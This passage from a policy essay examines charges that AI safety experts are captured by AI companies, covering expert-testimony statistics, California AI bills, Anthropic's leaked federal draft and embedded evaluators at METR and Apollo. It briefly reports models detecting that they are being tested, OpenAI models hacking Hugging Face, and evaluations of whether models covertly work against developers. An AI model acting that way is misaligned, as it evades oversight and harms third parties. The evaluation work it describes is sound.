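Imagine that you think there is a 50 percent chance that some danger is real, and you ask an independent expert. If the danger is real, she will warn you with probability 0.9. If it isn't, she will mistakenly warn you with probability 0.1. After she gives a warning, the chance that the danger is real is

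(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

Now suppose you ask a compromised expert who gains something from warnings. He also warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real, but with probability 0.6 if it isn't. His warning raises the chance only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

If you first took him for an independent expert and then learned that he wasn't, your estimate of the chance that the danger is real should fall from 90 percent to 60, which is still above the 50 you started with. Neither expert's warning lowers that chance. A warning would lower it only if the expert were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and hardly any critic alleges that.

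The direction of the bias matters too. If the compromised expert says there is no danger, your estimate should fall to 20 percent, because someone with a reason to warn has told you not to worry. An expert with the opposite bias might warn with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. A warning from that expert should raise your estimate to 80 percent, but reassurance should lower it only to 40 percent. So a critic needs to say which way the captor pushes the experts before anyone can tell how to discount their advice.

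A biased expert is therefore still useful to a government that knows about the bias. The damage comes when the government treats his warning as independent and acts as though the danger were 90 percent likely.

The three charges damage expert evidence in different ways, and the differences are clearer with several experts. Industry capture gives each expert a reason to prefer one answer, but biased experts can still be quite informative in large numbers. If ten experts like the compromised one all give warnings, and their errors are independent, the chance that the danger is real rises to 98 percent. In practice the figure would be lower, because a payment that tempts one expert will often tempt the others in the same situations.

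In cultural capture, the experts share their mistakes. Ten warnings from independent experts would leave almost no doubt. But if nine of them took their opinion from the tenth, the ten warnings are no stronger evidence than one. The chance stays at 90 percent, and asking more people from the same circle doesn't change it.

Epistemic capture produces an unrepresentative sample of experts. A funder might search among 100 honest and independent experts, each as good as the first one, for five who think the danger is real, and pay them to advise the government. Even if there is no danger, about ten of the 100 will mistakenly believe in it, so the funder can find five about 98 percent of the time. The government will therefore hear five sincere warnings almost as often when there is no danger as when there is, and its estimate of the probability of danger should rise from 50 percent to only about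 51. If it wrongly treated the five as a random sample, it would be more than 99.99 percent sure. The remedy in this case is to find out what the other 95 think.

All of this applies to experts' testimony. Their motives matter less when they also publish data and arguments that others can check. A proven charge is a good reason to check that work, and if the results hold up, it matters little who paid for them.

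### What sponsorship does to drug studies

Medical researchers have measured how far funding predicts conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to agree with their results (0.70 to 0.98). There were too few data to say whether they reported harms differently.

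The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and more often kept patients or researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. Someone who checked their methods in the usual way could therefore miss the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors can influence a study, including how they frame the question, which results they report and how they "spin" them. It also quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, as saying it provides "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review itself rates the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Companies might also sponsor more studies of products that already look promising, which would explain some of the difference.

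A ratio of 1.27 can matter a lot. Suppose half of all drugs work and independent studies are right 90 percent of the time. Half of the independent studies would then be favourable, compared with 63.5 percent of the sponsored ones. If all the extra favourable results came from drugs that don't work, a drug with a favourable sponsored study would have a 71 percent chance of working, compared with 90 percent for a drug with a favourable independent study. Favourable sponsored studies would therefore be much less informative, but a doctor who ignored every sponsored study would also lose a lot of information.

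Expert advice shows a similar pattern. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2020) covered guidelines, advisory committees, opinion pieces and literature reviews. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the product (1.09 to 1.44). The result was uncertain for each type of document separately, and 15 of the review's 21 studies may have compared documents that also differed in other ways.

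Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of influences other than money, which covered twelve guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so the difference could be due to chance. Even in medicine, there is decent evidence about the influence of money but almost none about the influence of identity or conviction. This makes charges of cultural and epistemic capture harder to support with numbers, but it doesn't mean these influences are weaker.

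### From "captured" to "abolish it"

People who find capture often want to remove the regulation. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a 2002 study by the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues of the rules for starting a business in different countries. They found no visible social benefit from strict rules, which seemed to help mainly politicians and bureaucrats. Djankov and others at the World Bank then set up a programme to encourage governments to relax such rules. Carpenter and Moss object that the study treated regulation as either good and in the public interest or bad and captured.

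If capture is weak, abolishing the regulation makes the public worse off, so the sensible response is to reduce the capture. Even strong capture doesn't always justify abolition. When an industry has made a regulator too lenient, having no regulator could be worse, and a government may do better to replace the regulator, as France did with its drug regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

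Wallach defends the older critics on different grounds. He argues that, whatever the faults of their evidence, their theory helped persuade American politicians of both parties to deregulate airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone calls, and there is now a consensus that the public benefited. His point about the results is fair, but cheaper flights were a good reason for deregulation whether or not the airlines had captured their regulators, and politicians could have debated that reason directly.

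Engstrom would ask what would replace the captured institution. Congress could write more detailed laws and leave less to agencies, but he notes that members from Iowa tend to end up on its agriculture committees. Courts tend to favour wealthier parties that go to court often. The same question applies to experts. A government that dismisses them still has to make decisions, and will end up listening to its own officials, to lobbyists or to other experts with their own patrons. Any of these could be less reliable than a biased expert whose bias the government understands.

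Accusers may have been captured too. Carpenter warns that universities, which might seem the obvious source of impartial judges of capture, increasingly depend on money from companies and governments. A think tank that accuses experts of serving an industry has donors, and its staff have friends, career hopes and beliefs that helped them get hired. If these influences are enough to discredit the experts, they are enough to discredit the think tank too.

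Wallach mainly complains that critics use the charge of capture to avoid arguing about policy. If they say that an official who wants looser bank rules has absorbed the bankers' outlook, they can dismiss the official's arguments without answering them, while arguments for stricter rules are still judged on their merits. He thinks Kwak's theory invites this. Kwak could reply that some officials really have absorbed the bankers' outlook, and that refusing to discuss it would protect them.

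An accuser's motives don't make the accusation false, just as an expert's motives don't make a warning false. If someone would allege capture whatever the facts were, their allegation isn't evidence of it, but they may still have found grant records or emails that anyone can read.

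## The charge that AI safety experts serve the AI companies

Some critics who say AI safety experts serve the AI companies allege entry-barrier capture, in which warnings of catastrophe help bring about rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Others allege corrosive capture, in which companies use safety research and voluntary promises to persuade governments that laws are unnecessary. Both charges are mainly about companies and governments, so critics need further evidence to extend them to independent experts.

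### Warnings as a way to keep competitors out

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, made the best-known accusation in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who supported Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Regulation would protect the cartel from competition by startups and by open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the biggest banks had after the 2008 financial crisis.

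He also accused some experts directly, writing that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too. But the employers he had in mind were universities, think tanks, activist groups and the media. An expert funded by a university or a donor isn't serving an AI company, so this part of his argument is closer to a charge of epistemic capture.

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, accused a single company, Anthropic, of regulatory capture while he was the White House's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. His accusation was that Anthropic had captured state legislatures,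 and it did not involve independent experts.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, came closer to accusing experts in September 2026. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he objected to people close to OpenAI and Anthropic funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. He said that safety "is a real thing", but that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from an oligopoly that included it, so he is a more credible accuser than Andreessen, whose startups might have to follow the rules. But these groups, like Yandle's Baptists, may have wanted the rules anyway, and Lonsdale didn't show that the money had changed what they asked for.

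A rule works as a barrier only if it hurts small companies more than large ones. Suppose complying with a safety rule costs $10 million a year. That adds 1 percent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion a year on training models, but 50 percent to the costs of a startup that spends $20 million. The charge therefore depends on which companies a rule covers. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 on catastrophic risks, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The heaviest duties in SB 53, the state's weaker law of 2025, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup might still worry that it will grow past the threshold, or that larger companies will stop releasing models it can use for free.

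Wei and colleagues found little support for the entry-barrier version in their interviews with AI policy experts. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee thought barriers to entry didn't matter when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps newcomers out. Another said in early 2024 that AI developers hadn't yet commercialised their products, so they weren't trying to protect their markets through regulation. That second reason no longer holds. By October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell its shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

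### Safety work as a substitute for law

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They included congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks, but nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The most commonly mentioned channels of influence were these:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
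|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, which also depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians who want to be seen with a "cool tech CEO" |
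| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

These figures show how many interviews mentioned a channel as important, not how often that channel changes a policy. Wei and colleagues' sample was also small and not random.

Safety came up in the interviews mostly as part of agenda-setting. Some interviewees worried that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's promise of stronger precautions as its models become more capable, would set the terms for later laws. Wei and colleagues add that this self-regulation can often be beneficial. But the companies most often appealed to innovation and competition with China, and they used some of their influence against safety experts. One interviewee said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that engineers who really understand AI aren't afraid of it.

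Most of these accounts are about the capture of politicians and officials. Independent experts appear mainly in the discussion of academic capture, where a former congressional staffer described companies supporting people whose sincere beliefs already suited them, much as happened with the heart drugs. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference on fairness and accountability, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind. A large percentage had, so dismissing experts for past affiliation would also mean dismissing many of the companies' academic critics.

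Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, revolving doors and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without doing anything meaningful. Two team members read each of 100 articles and recorded the mechanisms it described, finding 249 instances in total. The team accuses companies, and governments that go along with them. Researchers appear mostly as people the companies fund.

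The total depends heavily on the choice of articles. The team drew 25 of them from a collection its own experts had compiled, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The readers also often disagreed before they discussed their answers, recording exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35.

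Birhane and colleagues' list is also broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. One of the most frequent mechanisms was disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, which a company can break without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their 249 instances are reported tactics, and nobody has shown how many worked.

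Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, come closest to criticising safety work itself. They argue that companies can use evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, to head off binding rules. The argument has four steps:

1. A company promises to take extra precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.
2. It describes the tests as rigorous, so the government can rely on its promise.
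3. It also describes the science of testing as young, so legislators should wait and support more research.
4. The research makes the tests more credible, which strengthens the case for relying on promises.

Companies have said such things. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of AI risk evaluation was "nascent". A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047 that the newness of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But a company might be able to use a test to decide when to be careful even if the test is too crude to write into law. Yew and Judge also don't show that any legislature held back because of this argument.

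Independent experts have a secondary role in this account. Outside evaluators and government safety institutes lend credibility to the companies' tests, and some independent researchers get grants from a fund that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to pay for. Yew and Judge compare this to the position of the credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to give good ratings to the banks that paid them. They don't claim that the tests are useless or that the evaluators are dishonest. Both have worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, one of the best-known centres for AI safety research, so their criticism of the companies comes from within the expert community.

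### Alexander's three premises

The most direct reply to the entry-barrier charge is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). He considers theories that AI companies warn of disaster to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, or to get everyone else banned. He calls all of them "clearly false", for three reasons.

His first reason is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. According to Alexander, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. In the previous round of the survey, in 2023,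 the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on how the question described the outcome.

However the question is worded, a large share of academic AI researchers take the danger seriously, which is hard to explain if the companies invented it. But Alexander's figures don't compare company staff with outsiders, so they can't show that the two groups are equally worried. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster might still oppose every bill that Anthropic supports.

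Alexander also names individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in 2018 for their work on deep learning, both became campaigners on AI risk in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he left Google that year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a similar warning, probably also gave up millions.

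It would be odd to say that AI companies were paying the people in Alexander's examples to warn about AI. But Alexander chose those examples, and researchers who leave a company unworried about AI don't usually make the news. The examples also can't show that the experts formed their views independently of one another, since people can leave a company and keep the same friends, donors and beliefs.

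The second premise is that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who didn't yet work in the technology industry, talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on superintelligence, about its dangers. In a 2017 podcast interview, Amodei, then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, said he hoped competing AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a blog post of February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched.

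This is good evidence that the leaders didn't make up their fears to sell a product. It doesn't rule out capture, because people who believe AI is dangerous still have to decide which rules to support, and a company's financial interest could influence its choice between two bills. We can't infer from Amodei's record from 2013 why Anthropic wanted a particular clause in 2026.

Alexander's remaining premise is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". This has some merit, because people who hear that your product might kill them may want to ban it, and legislators who believe you could shut you down along with your competitors. Politicians have not always welcomed the warnings, either. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals for federal rules have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But companies sometimes do foolish things,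 and a risky strategy can succeed. The companies' requests while legislators were writing bills are better evidence of what they wanted.

Even if all three premises are correct, they rebut only the accusation that the warnings are insincere. A company could sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, say so for years, and still lobby for weak rules because it trusts itself more than it trusts the government.

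### What the companies asked for

Most large AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta, fought SB 1047, although it would have applied only to the most expensive models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that large parts of the industry pushed against it "with all their might", around the time that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to voluntary testing by the US government. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models, according to Yew and Judge.

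Anthropic took a middle position, which Amodei describes in a post of December 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), reproduces the post in translation. Amodei thought the governor, Gavin Newsom, would veto the bill unless at least one big AI company was willing to stay neutral, and all of them hated it. He spent several hours a day for weeks on the text and wrote much of a letter proposing changes. When the other companies still refused to soften their opposition, Anthropic published a cautious letter of support and Amodei phoned Newsom, who vetoed the bill anyway.

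Amodei says an investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, while many AI safety advocates attacked the company for wanting a weaker one. He thinks the advocates misread the politics, but even if he is right, they were clearly not following Anthropic's lead.

In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Amodei says that the company had drafted something stronger, and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other big AI company neutral. He says that the law then made it possible to push for stronger bills in states including Florida, Utah and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic helped pass the strongest one, in Illinois.

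The companies have also asked for weaker rules in Europe. In 2023, OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying the European Union not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, and Yew and Judge note that the final law does so, with some exceptions. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also described attempts to narrow the Act's definition of an advanced model. An open-source exemption helps small developers as well as Google, so Google would be unlikely to ask for one if it were trying to shut them out.

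The most awkward case for Anthropic is a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

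In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would make companies accept outside evaluation, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

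The draft would also have overridden state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic was therefore proposing to replace laws that it says it helped to pass. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, but Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. Hashim also found some good provisions, on company security and on models that escape control, but concluded that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won.

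Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to change the draft. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft put its published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a draft bill as a statement of what the sender is asking for. In December Amodei accepted responsibility, saying that the draft's override of state law was too broad and that he hadn't read the text. He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

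Amodei defends making the government go to court. He argues that an agency that can block any model it likes may become careless and approve too much, whereas one that has to justify itself to a judge will be more rigorous. This argument has merit, and he admits that Anthropic isn't unbiased. But the argument doesn't explain why the court should be told to weigh only the harm of blocking a model.

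### When companies allege capture

Accusing others of capture can also benefit a company financially. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies' accusations because they "seem to serve their own interests", and they give Andreessen and his firm as examples. A company that would lose money from a rule can oppose it more easily if the rule's supporters look corrupt. Wei and colleagues cite Adler, who found that talk of regulatory capture in Boston helped to legitimise the deregulation of the city's ride-for-hire industry.

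Both sides also spend money on politics. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found a political fund to promote policies that suit the industry. Amodei says that Anthropic has funded opposition to Leading the Future, a fund on the same side of the debate. Brockman's involvement also counts against Lonsdale's accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing the same kind of regulation.

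Amodei says he read up on the economics of regulation while working on SB 1047. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes almost no sense. He runs one of the accused companies, so his opinion is weak evidence.

### Applying the standard of proof

The entry-barrier charge fails because its supporters haven't identified a law that shuts out small developers. The bill they feared most would have covered only very expensive models, and most of the companies it was supposed to benefit helped defeat it. Anthropic did support some regulation that its competitors opposed, but a critic would need to show that it expected to gain from shutting them out. The $500 million threshold in SB 53 makes that hard to show, since it puts most of the burden on Anthropic and companies of similar or larger size.

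The evidence for corrosive capture is better. In Amodei's own account of SB 53, a legislator weakened a bill so that a large AI company wouldn't oppose it. A critic can therefore point to a change in policy and an action by industry that plausibly caused it. The account isn't complete proof, because Amodei has a reason to blame other companies for the result and people disagree about whether the stronger bill would have been better for the public. Anthropic's leaked draft is good evidence of what one company was willing to propose, but it hasn't changed any law. In both cases, the people who may have been captured are legislators rather than AI safety experts.

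Nobody has compared AI safety experts who have company money or jobs with similar experts who don't, as Fabo and colleagues did for central bank economists. The available evidence is how outside experts behaved when a company's interests were at stake. Many of them criticised Anthropic for being too cautious about SB 1047, and groups such as Encode and LawAI attacked its draft within days of the leak. Only a week earlier, Bengio had urged people who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the industry had captured them, at least for the experts who spoke up.

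It tells us less about people who work for the companies or need their permission to study a model. They may be less free to criticise, and those who disagree most strongly may already have resigned. One test would be for company staff and outsiders to assess the same model separately, to see whether the staff consistently find less danger. A few such comparisons exist. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluator METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A single case can't show a pattern, and METR's agreement would be stronger evidence if it had reached its conclusion without relying on Anthropic's information.

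Until someone runs such a test, governments have to decide how to treat advice from experts with company ties. The companies' record on actual bills mostly suggests that they gain from weak rules, so governments should be more sceptical when a company's researcher says a model is safe than when the same researcher says it isn't.

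## The charge that AI safety experts and AI companies share one culture

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. His example of a suitable evaluator was METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and predicted that METR's staff would largely spend the working day with their own friends or their boss's friends.

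The general charge is that evaluators, policy analysts and company researchers belong to one small social world, where people read the same forums, share offices and move between each other's employers. On this view, the outside experts come to see company staff as colleagues and are slow to think badly of them, even if no money changes hands. The charge applies Kwak's idea of cultural capture to AI safety experts instead of bank regulators.

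Gyges and Bak-Coleman (2026) are among the few critics who make the charge this directly. Bak-Coleman's essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing. Bak-Coleman describes a "revolving door" through which staff pass between companies, charities and evaluators, though much of the essay is about who funds the evaluators. Gyges doubts that "capture" is the right word, because METR was "never meaningfully independent". This is a fair point about the theory, since it is hard to say who captured whom if the experts and the company researchers were one group from the start.

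Other critics only imply that safety experts and AI companies share a culture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and who may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. But a field can be insular without being close to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, but these are mainly complaints about that movement.

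### One community, inside and outside the companies

Ahmed and colleagues studied this social world in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They wanted to know how the community forms its beliefs and passes them on, which they call its epistemic culture. They trace the field to three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself) that brought several communities together, and then examine four ways in which these ideas develop and spread:

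1. Online community-building, through careers advice and web forums.
2. Forecasts about AI.
3. Research papers.
4. Prize competitions.

An engineer at an AI company and the evaluator who tests its models may have had the same careers adviser, argued on the same forum and entered the same competition. In the abstract of a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Ahmed argued that the AI safety community keeps its influence on the global debate about AI because its members work across the tech industry, universities and policy organisations. She also described a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims".

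The study is good evidence that company researchers and outside experts share a culture. But by design it describes only one community in detail, not parallel groups such as researchers who work on the present-day harms of AI, so it can't show whether AI safety is more close-knit than other young fields.

It also doesn't suggest that the culture came from the companies. Effective altruism and the study of existential risk had their own followers before today's leading AI companies existed, and Amodei was discussing superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky before he worked in the industry. If company staff and outside experts agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, the staff may well have got the idea from the experts.

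To support the charge, a critic should look for beliefs that suit the companies better. These might include the belief that building the most powerful models is fine as long as a careful company does it, or that companies have good reasons for keeping most of their evidence secret. The critic would then have to show that the experts adopted these beliefs only after they began working with the companies.

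### Identity, status and friendship

Kwak's first mechanism is identity, and careers in AI safety give people many chances to identify with AI companies. Paul Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI, then left to found the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. He went on to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, said the timing was more like a public relations move than good governance.

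Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, was a research fellow at a Georgetown University think tank, ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now heads the evaluator Guidelight. People also move between evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator.

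The same organisations also work with governments. METR lists partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR has about 35 employees, so a small group helps companies and governments on both sides of the Atlantic decide how dangerous a model is.

But a list of former employers doesn't show where someone's loyalties lie. Daniel Kokotajlo also used to work at OpenAI, and he is one of its best-known critics. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that former company staff have sold their shares or changed their minds. His reply is that the problem is the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend. This is a good reason for evaluators to keep their distance from the companies, but it isn't evidence that anyone's judgement has changed.

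Evaluators could at least make these ties easier to see. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist has evaluators state whether staff "simultaneously work" for the company they are evaluating or its direct competitors, so someone who left the company last week can answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure of the talks, but the checklist still recorded "No". Because a possible job is a material incentive, this case is better evidence of industry capture than of a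 shared culture.

Status is harder to document. Company researchers work at highly valued firms and use models that nobody outside has seen, while evaluators earn nonprofit salaries, so some evaluators are probably impressed by them. But the interviewees who told Wei and colleagues about capture through status were mostly talking about politicians, and it is reasonable to listen to people who know more about a model. Some of the field's most admired figures, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also get none of their standing today from working at an AI company.

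The evidence about relationships is better, and much of it comes from METR. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges says that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside, and that METR probably would too under those rules. One tie Gyges mentions is through Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked in some of its early work. He used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

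In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It acknowledged that its need for "strong working relationships" with the companies had affected how it did so. It let any company drop out silently, challenged relatively few redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

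This is probably the best evidence for the charge, because it describes actual decisions. Leaving out a claim you can't defend isn't wrong, unless METR would have kept an equally shaky claim that flattered the companies. But the admission doesn't show that friendship was the cause. METR needs the companies' permission to do its work, so even an evaluator who disliked everyone at Anthropic would have had the same reason to be tactful. That pressure would remain if METR moved out of Constellation. Zingales described a similar pressure on economists who depend on companies for data.

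### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators want to work inside AI companies because they can't learn enough from outside. Until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage there. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's models recently hacked the startup Hugging Face, and Apollo says tests of the final version couldn't have caught the underlying problem because it arose much earlier in development.

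In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they got company equipment and workspace in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, although it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make everything public because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. But evaluators who have seen it can tell the public what they concluded.

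A month later OpenAI agreed to let in four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot.

| Evaluator | Host | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results, with six staff in the company's offices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, with six staff over four months |
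| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests, on site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators can publish their findings, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and to remove confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo announced. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

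That last rule could matter a great deal, because an employee's private doubts about a safety test may be among the most useful things an evaluator hears, and the company decides whether to confirm them. The rule also protects OpenAI from gossip, which is a real problem when six visitors have lunch with the staff every day.

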